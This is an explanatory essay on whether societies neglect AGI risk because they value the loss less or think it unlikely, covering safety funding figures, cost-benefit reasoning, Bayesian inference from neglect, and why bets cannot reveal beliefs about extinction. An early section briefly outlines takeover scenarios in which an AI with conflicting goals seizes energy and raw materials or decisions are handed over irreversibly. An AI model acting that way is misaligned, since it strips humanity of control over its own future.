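# Do societies neglect AGI risk because they value it less or because they think it unlikely?

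## Why a society might spend little on a risk

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Several of the world's largest companies are trying to build it. Researchers disagree about when they will succeed, and a few argue that AGI already exists. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) lists published dates ranging from 2027 to 2047 for AI that does every economically valuable task better than people can, which is a somewhat higher threshold than AGI.

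AGI risk here means the chance that AGI causes an existential catastrophe, which is either human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. Growiec and Prettner describe two ways in which AI could take over. Firms and governments may hand over more and more decisions because machines decide faster and more cheaply, until nobody can take those decisions back. Or an AI system whose goals conflict with human ones may gain control of energy and raw materials that people need. Other writers, many of them economists, think both the fear of extinction and the hope of explosive growth are hugely exaggerated. People also disagree about which outcomes count as catastrophes. Some people would object to a future in which machines run everything and humans live comfortably without any say, while others would consider it a fair bargain.

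A society may spend little on reducing the risk of a catastrophe because it thinks the catastrophe unlikely, because it cares less than other societies do about the loss, or because it cannot act on its beliefs and preferences. We can't tell which explanation is right from its spending alone.

### Spending on AI safety and on AI

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to make advanced AI less dangerous. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), from the charitable grants platform Manifund, tallies philanthropic funding for this work.

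| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Seven smaller funders | 32 | 138 |
| Sum | 566 | 1,852 |

The totals are simple sums and are less exact than they look. Manifund warns that many entries are guesses and that some money is counted twice, when a large funder gives it to a smaller one and again when the smaller one passes it on. More than half of the 2026 total comes from Coefficient Giving, a foundation called Open Philanthropy until 2025, and its $1 billion covers all the catastrophic risks it works on, not just AI.

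On the other hand, the table leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety research and most of what governments spend. The missing government spending may be large. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, a 2026 history of the field on the forum LessWrong, government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, and venture investors have put about $268 million into safety startups.

Spending on AI itself is far larger. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to make $720 to $740 billion in capital investments in 2026. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) gives close to $750 billion for the same four companies and labels it AI-related, but that figure is so close to their total capital investment that it probably includes ordinary warehouses and offices too. On these numbers, the four companies invest about as much in a day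 as the funders in the table expect to give in a year. Even if companies and governments together spent nine times as much on safety as the philanthropists do, the four companies would still invest about $40 for every dollar spent on safety.

That ratio does not establish that anyone spends too little on safety, because data centres are expensive and a good idea for training a safer system may be cheap. Whether spending is too low depends on how much danger the next million dollars of safety work would remove.

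### When effort is worthwhile

A simple rule captures this. Let Δp be the amount by which a precaution lowers the probability of a harm, L the value of what the harm would destroy, and C the cost of the precaution. The effort is worthwhile when

Δp × L > C.

Suppose one person sees a 1% chance of losing 1,000, and another sees a 10% chance of losing 100. Each faces an expected loss of 10, so each should be willing to pay up to 10 to remove the danger, or up to 5 to halve it. An onlooker who sees both pay 5 cannot tell which one thinks the harm more likely and which one has more to lose. A later section proves that this difficulty is general.

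The two cases match only because the measure removes the same share of the danger in both. A measure that cut the probability by one percentage point in each case would be worth 10 to the first person and 1 to the second. The rule also assumes that people weigh a small chance of a huge loss the same as a larger chance of a smaller one. Someone who especially dreads the huge loss would pay more than the rule predicts.

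When two parties spend differently on the same risk, the probability gap is the part of their disagreement that comes from different estimates of how likely the harm is, and the value gap is the part that comes from caring differently about the same outcomes.

The philosopher Huw Price (2023) uses the rule to argue, in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, that a danger that could do enormous harm deserves attention even at odds that would excuse ignoring a smaller one. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. NASA's management told the official inquiry that it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. NASA engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about 1 in 100. The engineers' figure implies 0.07 expected deaths per launch, compared with 0.00007 if management believed it had met its target. A gap that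 large could explain the launch even if the managers cared about the crew as much as the engineers did. But when engineers at the contractor Thiokol asked for a delay because of the cold the day before the launch, a shuttle manager asked whether they wanted him to wait until April, which suggests he was also thinking about the drawbacks of a delay. Both a low estimate of the risk and a reluctance to delay may have influenced the decision, and the shuttle would have launched under either explanation.

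Price also thinks that the principle puts the heavier burden of proof on people who want to set the worry aside, because wrongly dismissing a danger to the whole species does so much more harm than a false alarm. This is a good argument for investigating AGI risk. It is less useful for setting a budget, since the probability and the loss can both be large while Δp, the difference that money would make, stays close to zero. False alarms also do harm if they postpone medicines or wealth that AI would have brought.

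### What a society may value differently

Two societies could agree on the chance of catastrophe, and on what a given effort would do about it, and still differ over L.

People differ most in how they value future generations. Economists usually discount the future, counting a gain or loss for less the later it comes. At 3% a year, a loss of 1,000 counts as 228 if it comes in fifty years and as 52 if it comes in a century. Longtermism is the view that the effects of present choices on the far future are among the most important moral considerations, because so many people may live then. Longtermists generally refuse to count a person's welfare for less merely because it comes later. They include everyone who would otherwise have lived in the loss from extinction, while someone who counts only people alive today puts the loss at about eight billion lives cut short. Even if both put the probability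 of extinction at 1%, they may disagree about the right budget by a factor of many thousands.

People also tend to care less about those who live far away. A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude; Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), asking whether AI is the best use of the money, points out that American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, while charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell save a life in poor countries for about $5,000. This 2,000-fold gap is also evidence about values. Hardly anyone in a rich country doubts that people elsewhere die of preventable diseases, so a low estimate of the harm cannot explain the gap, although some people doubt that aid works, which is a doubt about Δp. The United States has roughly 4% of the world's people, so if its government counted only its own citizens, it would leave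 out most of the loss from a global catastrophe.

People also consider their own survival. An eighty-year-old who expects AGI in thirty years has little to fear from it personally, unlike a twenty-year-old. Someone with an incurable illness may want AI to advance quickly even if that endangers others. Some people care about humanity as such, and would mourn the loss of its languages and sciences as well as the deaths of individuals. Others think extinction is bad only for the people who die in it, and a few would welcome machines as humanity's successors.

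The hoped-for benefits of AI weigh against all of this. Growiec and Prettner find that a benevolent planner acting for humanity, with realistic aversion to risk, would spend heavily to prevent extinction and might even forgo the technology if some danger remained. But if extra consumption keeps adding to human welfare without limit, the benefits of abundance may outweigh the chance of extinction, though the planner would still spend a good deal to reduce that chance. A later section covers how much spending such calculations justify. A strong desire for AI's benefits explains resistance to slowing AI down better than it explains a small research budget, because most safety research does not delay those benefits.

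### Doubts about tractability, coordination failure and the missing estimate

A society may spend little on a risk even if it thinks the risk is likely and cares about preventing it. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) examined why researchers on AI and society choose such different problems. They separate moral disagreements, such as whether people alive today or the worst off should get priority, from factual ones about how fast AI will progress and how severe its harms will be. They also identify doubts about whether anyone can do useful work on advanced AI yet.

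Those doubts concern tractability, or how much a given effort would lower the probability of the harm. Prunkl and Whittlestone quote the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, a problem nobody can work on productively because nobody has set foot there. A person can hold this view and still think the catastrophe likely. For example, someone might see a 10% chance of losing 1,000 but expect a research programme to lower that chance by only a thousandth of a percentage point. By the rule above, the programme is worth 0.01.

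Doubts of this kind are easily mistaken for doubts about forecasts. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on its coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone conclude that Etzioni and Bostrom disagreed more about how important and tractable the work was than about dates. Their public dispute still looked like one about forecasts, and an outsider who could see only a society's budget would find it even harder to tell which kind of doubt lay behind it.

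Coordination failure occurs when parties recognize a risk and care about it but still spend too little on it, because each bears the cost of acting and shares the benefit with others. Suppose a measure costs 30 and would benefit each of ten countries by 10. Together they would gain 100, but a country that paid for the measure alone would lose 20. A later section gives a fuller model of such shared benefits. Competition can have a similar effect on companies. Growiec and Prettner argue that a firm that would prefer to keep people in charge of its decisions may have to stop doing so, because rivals that automate everything will undercut it.

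Governments may also spend little because they are slow. In an interview summarised in TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, Alexander Berger, who heads Coefficient Giving, defends philanthropy's role in AI safety by arguing that governments will not move as fast as philanthropists can. He adds that the AI safety institutes of the United States and Britain have struggled to keep their staff. If he is right, public spending falls short partly because people who already accept that the problem is real lack the capacity to act on it.

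Finally, a person may have formed no estimate at all. Someone who has never considered whether AI could end human life has not judged it improbable or decided that it would be no great loss. That person has no value for Δp to put into the rule, and so spends nothing. A whole society can also lack an estimate if nobody is responsible for making one. Price observed in 2023 that NASA at least had institutions with a duty to assess the engineers' warnings, while nobody had yet built such institutions for AI. Several governments have since founded institutes that test AI systems, but this does not mean that voters or legislators have formed an estimate.

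### Neglect by whose standard

A society neglects a risk, as the term is used here, if it spends less on it than a given judge's own probabilities and values would justify. Two judges can therefore disagree about the same budget, and either could be wrong. For example, a disaster might cause 1,000 in damage, and a society might spend only 5 on it when a programme costing 50 would prevent it. A judge who thinks the disaster has a 10% chance of happening values the full programme at 100 and considers the society negligent. A judge who thinks the chance is 0.1% values it at only 1 and considers even the 5 wasteful.

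The complaints about AI spending are judgements of this kind. Growiec and Prettner call the current underinvestment in safety alarming. Impatient_Longtermist compares an estimate that the world spent just over $100 million on AI safety in 2024 with a cost-benefit calculation by the economist Charles Jones, and finds that spending was thousands of times too low. A reader who thinks the danger is far smaller than these authors assume, or the research far less effective, has no reason to accept either conclusion.

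Some sceptics go further and deny that the field is neglected at all, since large AI companies, universities and several governments already work on it. Inside the field, PierreChuzeville (2026) warns in a forum post, *AI safety philanthropic capital*, of a possible "funding shock" from new philanthropic money and asks how much of that money AI safety could use well.

Charitable funders often call a problem neglected when few resources go to it, so that the next dollar is likely to do a lot of good. By that standard AI safety is becoming less neglected. The sums in Manifund's table more than triple in a year, although part of the rise comes from funders with no figure for 2025. The judge who puts the danger at 10% can accept this and still think the total is much too small. Berger expects AI fortunes to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, some of which would go to AI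 safety, but his projection assumes that Anthropic and OpenAI go public as planned. TNW points out that a fall in AI valuations would shrink the budget for examining these companies' systems.

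## Whether neglect is evidence that the risk is small

Most people do little about AGI risk. If this is simply because they care about different things, their inaction gives someone who worries about AGI no reason to doubt her own estimate of the danger. If they have thought about it and consider the danger small, she should ask whether they are right. In 2013, the philosopher Nick Beckstead and several readers argued in the comments under his LessWrong post *Common sense as a prior* about how to interpret such inaction.

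A prior is the probability a person gives to a claim before considering new evidence. Beckstead's rule is to use as a prior what a broad group of trustworthy people would believe if they had the same evidence and were trying to be accurate. In practice, a person finds out what such people think, then estimates what they would think if they also knew what she knows. She should judge trustworthiness by signs that many others would accept, such as success in science or business, because people who impress her personally tend to share her blind spots. As a rough guide, Beckstead suggests the top 10% of people with an Ivy League-equivalent education. Their opinion is only a starting point, and someone with an unusual view can test that view by trying to convince them.

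He also gives people's conclusions more weight than the reasons they offer. In Java, villagers treated children's night blindness by dripping the juice of roasted lamb's liver into their eyes. They then fed the children the rest of the liver, but didn't consider this part of the treatment. Liver is rich in vitamin A, so the custom worked for a reason the villagers didn't know. Likewise, an official might be right to ignore AGI even if she defends her choice badly.

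### The exchange between Tomasik and Sinick

Beckstead's rule is about beliefs, but outsiders mostly see people's actions. Brian Tomasik, an essayist who writes about reducing suffering, objected that actions depend on values as well as probabilities. He thought most elites ignored efforts to shape advanced AI because they refused to pursue very small chances of very large gains and did not value outcomes in strict proportion to the number of lives at stake, not because they considered the chance of making a difference astronomically small. He wanted any unusual conduct of his own to come from unusual moral beliefs, with his factual beliefs staying close to everyone else's.

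Jonah Sinick, whose conversations with Beckstead had helped to prompt the post, asked how Tomasik knew this. He pointed out that people do sometimes act on small chances of extinction, such as by searching for asteroids that might hit the Earth. He also warned that people with unusual values can easily misread others' inaction. They take up a cause because it serves their values, notice that others don't, and attribute this to the others' different values. But if their factual beliefs were right, the same cause or a similar one might serve the others' values too, in which case the others' inaction is evidence against those beliefs.

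The higher the claimed probability of an AGI catastrophe, the less well differences in values explain why people neglect it. Suppose a longtermist thinks there is a 10% chance that AGI will kill everyone within thirty years. Her neighbour doesn't care about future generations, but he loves his children. If he agreed with her about the 10%, he would want someone to protect them, so his lack of interest in the far future can't fully explain why he does nothing. If she instead put the chance at one in ten million and justified her work by the vast number of people who may live later, he would have little reason to act even if she were right, so his inaction would be almost no evidence against her estimate.

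In reply, Tomasik agreed that when probability times utility is small, an observer can't tell which factor is small. He still attributed most of the gap to values, because he had heard no good argument that work on AI had a negligible chance of success, and because he knew that many people dislike such wagers even when they accept the premises. When other people stated their probabilities, they were usually close to his, though he admitted that larger disagreements might exist among people who had never stated theirs.

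That is a serious weakness in his argument. The people who gave numerical estimates of AI outcomes, especially in 2013, mostly took the subject seriously already, so their agreement with Tomasik is weak evidence of a finance minister's views. Sinick preferred to stay agnostic about how far values explain people's choice of causes. He added that capable people who want to do good often work on whatever they are best at without comparing causes. A malaria researcher who stays in her field has not necessarily judged AGI to be safe.

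### How far neglect should move an estimate

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the disagreement more precise. Suppose a person thinks the chance of catastrophe from AGI is either 10% (a large risk) or 0.1% (a small one), and considers the two equally likely. Her overall estimate is about 5%. She then learns that society neglects the problem. Since she started at even odds, the probability that the risk is large becomes

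P(large | neglect) = P(neglect | large) / [P(neglect | large) + P(neglect | small)].

The result depends on how often a society would neglect the problem in each case.

| Chance of neglect if the risk is large | Chance of neglect if it is small | Chance that the risk is large, given neglect | Her new estimate of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 34% | 3.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 49% | 4.9% |

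If a society would respond to a large risk half the time, its failure to respond is moderate evidence that the risk is small, but it lowers an observer's estimate of the risk by less than a third. If the society would probably neglect the risk whether it was large or small, its neglect is almost no evidence of the risk's size.

These figures are invented, and the important one is the chance of neglect when the risk is large. A society acts on a large risk only if it recognises the risk and then has the will and ability to respond. If it recognises the risk with probability 0.8 and then responds with probability 0.625, it acts half the time. If the second probability is only 0.125, because people care little about the loss or cannot coordinate, it acts a tenth of the time. Lowering the first probability to 0.16 instead, because nobody is looking, has the same effect. She can't use the calculation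 to find out why society neglects AGI, because she needs a view about that before she can choose the numbers.

Some evidence supports the higher figure of 0.9. Growiec and Prettner note that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have mentioned probabilities of doom of about 10–25% in interviews and have kept building AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that developers who worry about catastrophe stay in the race because of a coordination failure. If people who think the risk is that high build AI anyway, a society's failure to stop them is weak evidence that the risk is low.

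Another commenter, Wei Dai, gave an example in which experts' silence was weak evidence of safety. By his account, the makers of Blu-ray discs paid a reputable firm several million dollars for a copy-protection system, presumably after checking with other consultants. One analyst expected it to hold for ten years, but someone broke it within a month of the first discs that used it. Wei Dai suspected that most cryptographers privately thought such systems hopeless, but that the consultants had no reason to tell their clients so. He said the buyers should have asked whether they would have heard about a weakness if there had been one. The same question applies to anyone reassured by official calm about AGI.

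Governments that neglect AGI also shouldn't each be counted as a separate piece of evidence, because they read the same newspapers and watch one another. Suppose the chance that the risk is large starts at 50%, and each government would neglect a large risk with probability 0.5 and a small one with probability 0.95. If ten governments neglect AGI and reached their views independently, the chance that the risk is large falls to about 0.2%. If nine of them merely copied the first, it falls only to 34%, the same as for one government alone.

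She would learn more from seeing a society act than from seeing it neglect the risk. On the first row's figures, a society has a 50% chance of acting on a large risk and a 5% chance of acting on a small one, so seeing it act would raise the probability that the risk is large from 50% to 91%. The recent growth in safety funding is much weaker evidence, because most of the money comes from a few foundations that were already worried.

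### Whether the people in charge are trying to be right

A society is more likely to recognise a large risk if its members try hard to be accurate. In *Common sense as a prior*, Beckstead expects people to try harder when accuracy serves their present interests, as it does in their jobs, and less hard when the rewards are distant. He considers his rule less helpful where people are unwilling to weigh arguments carefully to find out what is true, which he thinks is common in religion and politics.

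He also calls the rule weak when a person could gain a lot and lose little by ignoring received opinion, and would learn reasonably soon whether the bet had succeeded. Some startups fit this description, but AGI safety research fits it only in part. The research may cost little compared with the loss it could prevent, yet if no catastrophe occurs, it will be hard to tell whether the research was the reason.

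A commenter whom Beckstead calls Carl objected that this reasoning counts against Beckstead's own use of the rule. Beckstead wanted to apply it to charity and long-run policy, where people gain little personally by being right, so by his own account common opinion should be less reliable there. Beckstead accepted that this was a consideration. He replied that people's interests include their concern for others and for humanity's future, and that GiveWell had already won wide support for careful reasoning about how to do good. He was less sure that speculation about the very long run could win the same support.

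Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, made a narrower complaint in the same discussion. He thought the leading figures in AI had very little motive to find good answers about how to make it safe, and he rejected the suggestion that the stakes would make them more careful. On this view, a respected AI researcher's lack of concern is poor evidence that the risk is small, even if she is an excellent judge of everything else in her field.

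These arguments have changed since 2013. Large companies and several governments now have an immediate interest in AGI, so more people have a reason to form accurate views about it. But the companies also have a reason to believe whatever allows them to continue developing it.

### Refusing to bet on tiny probabilities

Tomasik attributed inaction mainly to people rejecting wagers like Pascal's. Blaise Pascal argued that even a small chance of infinite happiness made belief in God worthwhile. In a secular version, the same money might fund either a clinic that would certainly save 500 lives or a project with a one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion. The project would save 1,000 lives on average, but many people would choose the clinic.

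Such a refusal shows the person's attitude to risk, but not necessarily how much she values a billion lives. She might pay as much as any longtermist to save them if success were certain, and still decline when the odds are a million to one. Tomasik's other point, that most people do not value outcomes in proportion to the lives at stake, is about values. Someone who values outcomes this way would also turn down the gamble, but she would pay less than the longtermist even if success were certain, because she places less value on saving a billion lives.

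The explanation also works only for people who think the probability is tiny, and many AI researchers do not. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The 1,321 who answered that version of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A 5% chance is far larger than the tiny probabilities in Pascal's wager, and people routinely guard against much less likely dangers. Tomasik himself noted that people who claim to treat any probability below 1% as zero still wear seat belts.

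His explanation is stronger if it is about the chance of making a difference, which is how he first put it. A donor may believe that the risk is 5% and that her gift has a one in a hundred million chance of preventing the catastrophe. With eight billion people alive, the gift would save 80 lives on average, but it would almost certainly achieve nothing, and she may prefer to give elsewhere. Beckstead denied that trying to improve the far future was a Pascalian wager, because he thought many ordinary good deeds had a reasonable chance of helping later generations. Tomasik replied that any action taken now was extremely unlikely to make a pivotal difference.

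A government, unlike the donor, chooses whether to fund a whole programme, which might lower the risk by a percentage point if the research is any good. A dislike of long shots can therefore explain why individuals don't give, but it explains a legislature's neglect poorly unless the legislators also think the risk is tiny or the research hopeless.

### Inaction without a considered estimate

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, doubts that most inaction reflects a settled judgement. He points to a 2022 survey in which 48% of researchers who had recently published at two leading machine-learning conferences put at least a 10% chance on an extremely bad long-term outcome, such as extinction. He thought their public behaviour was far too calm for people who believed that. In his view, the field mostly assumes things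 will go well and that nothing needs to change until there is overwhelming evidence of danger.

Part of Bensinger's explanation is that researchers confuse cautious predictions with cautious decisions. He borrows Yudkowsky's example of a toll bridge. A cautious forecaster of the bridge's revenue assumes half the expected traffic, while a cautious engineer designs for ten times as much. A researcher who predicts modest effects from AGI may feel careful, although a decision based on her prediction could be reckless. Bensinger also thinks that people wait for someone else to raise the alarm, and that each person's silence reassures the rest. If so, even widespread calm among researchers may reflect very few independent opinions.

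*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) gives his account some support. Many of the AI experts it surveyed had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety, and those who knew least about them were also the least concerned about catastrophe. The survey can't show that ignorance caused their lack of concern, since people who find the danger implausible have little reason to read about it.

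One reader offered Bensinger a different interpretation, that many researchers distrust long abstract arguments without direct empirical support and so never treat extinction as a serious possibility. On this view, they will give a number when surveyed, but it may not correspond to anything they believe. The reader added that only about 17% of those invited had answered the 2022 survey, so the respondents may not have been typical.

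If this reader is right, the researchers' inaction reflects a judgement that the arguments for catastrophe are too speculative to act on. A worried person should take that judgement seriously when it comes from people who have studied the arguments, but give it much less weight when it comes from people who have never encountered them. Beckstead would add that no decision-maker can avoid the question entirely, because someone who says "I don't know" and then does nothing is acting as if the expected benefit of doing something were close to zero. But people can act this way without having examined the danger, and then their inaction gives others no reason to think it small.

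## Why choices alone do not reveal probabilities

A person's choices don't reveal how likely she thinks a danger is, even if she has examined it and acts on her conclusions. The same choices fit many different pairs of probabilities and values. Economists call this the identification problem. Mononen's *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity* gives the example of a government that wants more people to wear seat belts. If people leave them off because they think only reckless drivers crash, the government should tell them about the danger. If they leave them off because the belts are uncomfortable, it should make them more comfortable. A count of unbelted drivers doesn't show which policy would work. Likewise, evidence of danger might persuade a society that thinks an AGI catastrophe unlikely, but it would do little in a society that already accepts how likely it is and doesn't much mind the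 loss.

### Reading beliefs off bets

Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, who founded the modern theory of subjective probability, proposed measuring a person's beliefs by the bets she would accept. If she will pay up to 30 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains tomorrow, she is treating the chance of rain as 30%. A bet shows a belief that she is ready to act on, although asking her would be easier.

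De Finetti's method works for people who neither seek nor avoid risk. Ramsey started from an event that doesn't matter to the person in itself, such as a coin toss. If she doesn't care whether a prize depends on heads or tails, she gives each a probability of one half, and an observer can measure her other beliefs against that. Savage proved in 1954 that if a person's choices obey certain rules of consistency, an observer can describe her as maximising expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. His theorem allows for any attitude to risk, as long as it stays the same whichever event occurs.

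All three methods assume that a prize is worth the same to the person whichever event occurs. This is reasonable for a small bet on the weather, since $100 buys about as much in the rain as in the sun. It is much less reasonable when the event would change her life. Economists call utility state-dependent when a reward's value to a person depends on which event occurs.

### A wife's bet on her husband's recovery

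The standard example comes from Robert Aumann, who wrote to Savage about a man betting on whether his sick wife would survive an operation. Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, reverses the roles and adds numbers. A man is paralysed and may recover within a year. His wife would get more out of extra money if he were well. An insurer offers her a policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed, and she is indifferent between buying it and declining it.

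With the policy, she is $10,000 worse off if he recovers and $90,000 better off if he doesn't. If a dollar were worth the same to her in both cases, her indifference would mean that she gave him a 90% chance of recovery. But a dollar may be worth more to her in one case than in the other, so her indifference fits other probabilities equally well.

| Her belief that he will recover | Value of a dollar to her if he recovers, compared with if he doesn't |
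|---|---|
| 90% | the same |
| 50% | 9 times as much |
| 10% | 81 times as much |

Offering her more bets doesn't help. Suppose that one of n events will occur, that she gives event i the probability pᵢ, and that a prize x is worth uᵢ(x) to her if event i occurs. An option that pays xᵢ in event i then has the expected utility

EU = p₁u₁(x₁) + p₂u₂(x₂) + … + pₙuₙ(xₙ).

Now choose any positive number aᵢ for each event. Multiply each probability by its aᵢ, and divide the utility of every prize in that event by the same aᵢ. Each product of probability and utility stays as it was. The new probabilities may no longer add up to 1, so divide them all by their sum, K = a₁p₁ + … + aₙpₙ. This gives

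qᵢ = aᵢpᵢ / K and vᵢ(x) = uᵢ(x) / aᵢ.

The expected utility of every option is now EU / K. Dividing every score by the same positive number doesn't change the options' order, so a person with the new probabilities and utilities makes the same choices as before. Setting aᵢ = qᵢ / pᵢ produces any desired set of positive probabilities qᵢ. Even a complete record of the wife's choices among bets would therefore fit either a 1% or a 99% estimate of her husband's chances.

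The economist Edi Karni has used this rescaling to argue that Savage's theorem gives a unique probability only because economists adopt the convention that utility doesn't depend on the event. Nothing in a person's choices supports the convention. Savage told Aumann that this difficulty was serious but that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

The statisticians Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane and the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld showed that the probabilities an observer infers from someone's choices can depend on the currency in which the observer counts the prizes. Baccelli (2019) sketches their example in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*. Suppose that a euro will be worth one dollar if the government wins an election and two dollars if the opposition wins. A voter is indifferent between $100 if the government wins and $100 if the opposition wins.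 An observer who assumes that a dollar is worth the same to her whoever wins concludes that she gives each side a 50% chance. But $100 will be worth €100 if the government wins and €50 if the opposition wins, so she is also indifferent between those two euro prizes. An observer who assumes instead that a euro is worth the same to her whoever wins concludes from the same choices that she gives the government only a one in three chance.

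Savage's rules expose some cases of state-dependent utility but not others. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, describes several ways in which Aumann's husband might react to his wife's death. If grief made him more cautious with money, his bets would imply different probabilities at different stakes, and an observer would notice that something was wrong. But if he believed that she had an even chance of surviving, and would enjoy every sum half as much without her, his bets would be consistent, and an observer using Savage's method would wrongly conclude that he gave her a two in three chance. If he would be so devastated that money no longer mattered to him, he would pay nothing for a ticket that paid out on her death, and the observer would conclude that he considered her death impossible.

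Baccelli argues that in all these cases we can safely conclude only that a person who cares what she would receive in an event must think the event has some chance of occurring.

An insurer who only wants to predict which policies the wife will buy can correctly do so by assuming that she values a dollar equally in both cases. That assumption fails when someone wants to know what she believes. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) gives the example of an investor who wants a property expert's honest view of future house prices and doesn't care whether the expert buys a house. Anyone asking why a society neglects AGI risk likewise needs to know what the society believes, and predicting its choices is not enough.

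### Outside stakes

A person's existing wealth can distort her bets even if the event leaves her tastes unchanged. Kadane and Robert Winkler studied this in a 1988 paper that Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999) reprinted as *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*. The paper compares three ways of measuring an expert's belief: lotteries, promissory notes and scoring rules, which pay a forecaster according to her accuracy. If every extra dollar is worth the same to the expert, all three give her true probability. If extra dollars matter less to her as she gets richer, all three can give the wrong answer when she has something else at stake in the event. When she has nothing else at stake, lotteries still give her true probability, but promissory notes and scoring rules can give the wrong answer, though the error vanishes as the payments become very small.

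For example, a homeowner has $400,000 if her house stands and $100,000 if it burns down, and the value she gets from wealth rises with its square root. An extra dollar is then worth twice as much to her after a fire. If she thinks a fire has a 10% chance, she will pay up to about 18 cents for a small ticket that pays $1 if the house burns. An observer who didn't know about the house would think she put the chance at 18%. Investors also have outside stakes, which makes it harder to infer probabilities from asset prices, as a later section explains.

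### Betting on extinction

Extinction is an extreme case of the same problem, because nobody would be left to spend the winnings. A ticket that pays $1 million if humanity dies out before 2050 is worth nothing to its owner, whether she puts the chance at one in a million or at 50%. She would also sell such tickets for a cent each, since no buyer could collect. She behaves like Baccelli's devastated husband, and an observer who took such bets at face value would conclude that everybody considers extinction impossible. The bets also don't show how much she would mind extinction, because winning or losing money wouldn't change how much she would mind it.

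In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to avoid this difficulty by having the doubter pay first. They bet on whether AI that doesn't share human goals would end the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100 at once, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if any biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface on that date (Caplan 2017). If Yudkowsky is right, he will at least have had the use of the $100.

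Whether Yudkowsky should accept the bet depends both on how likely he thinks doom is and on how he values money now compared with money in 2030. If he values them equally, he breaks even at a 50% chance of doom, since his expected repayment is then $100. If he discounts his own future money at 3% a year, he breaks even at about 27%. At 5.5% a year, $200 in thirteen years is worth only $100 today, so he could accept the bet without believing in doom at all. If Caplan discounts at 3% and would otherwise have spent the $100, the bet is good for him as long as he puts the chance of doom below about 27%. He calls the worry fanciful, but someone who took it seriously could have made the same bet.

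The economist Scott Sumner raised a more basic objection in the comments. He asked how the bet differed from any other loan, since he wouldn't have to repay his mortgage if the world ended either. If Yudkowsky borrowed $100 from a bank at 3% above inflation, he would owe about $147 in 2030, compared with $200 under the bet. He would owe nothing on either if the world ended, so the bank loan would be better however likely he thought doom was. If banks would charge him 10% above inflation, the bet would be better, again whatever he believed. Caplan's beliefs are also irrelevant if he would otherwise have saved the money until 2030, because his savings would be useless after the end of the world too. Caplan describes the bet as mainly a wager that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%.

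The two men's motives also make it harder to infer probabilities from the bet. Yudkowsky said he had lost two large bets in 2016 while Caplan kept winning his, and joked that he made this one to put Caplan's luck on the side of humanity's survival. He stressed that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong view about the odds. One reader pointed out that Caplan also risked not being repaid, since a person who expects the world to end has little reason to save for the repayment. Another thought the sums were too small to show that either man was sincere. The bet did put their disagreement on public record, which Sumner accepted as a good enough reason to make it.

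Caplan has since made a similar bet on much steeper terms. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) reports that he paid $250 to Greg Colbourn, who will owe him $500, adjusted for inflation, at the start of 2030 if the world is still here. Doubling in less than four years means a real interest rate of at least 19% a year. Someone who discounted at 3% and had no other way to borrow would accept only if she thought the probability of doom was at least about 44%. But anyone who could borrow at a lower rate would do better with a loan, however pessimistic she was. Colbourn's acceptance therefore suggests that he either lacked access to low-interest credit or wanted to make a public point.

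Caplan adds that he has never met a believer in AI doom who claims to be borrowing massively to enjoy the last few years, as he thinks they all should. Borrowing is a better test of belief than his bets, because heavy borrowing would cost a believer a great deal if she were wrong. But her decision to borrow also depends on her values. Someone who thinks doom is 30% likely sees a 70% chance of having to live with her debts, and she may not think a few years of luxury are worth it.

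### Identifying a belief by proxy

Tsakas offers a way to recover beliefs from bets even when the bettor has a stake in the event. The observer adds a second uncertain fact, the proxy, which is related to the event but which the bettor wouldn't care about once she knew how the event had turned out. One of his examples is a gene. Suppose that 23% of men carry a gene with no effect except on recovery from the husband's illness, and that the wife doesn't know whether he has it. The observer asks her how likely it is that he carries the gene if he recovers, and how likely if he doesn't. She answers 50% and 20%. If p is her probability that he will recover, then

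23 = 50p + 20(1 − p),

so p = (23 − 20) / (50 − 20) = 10%.

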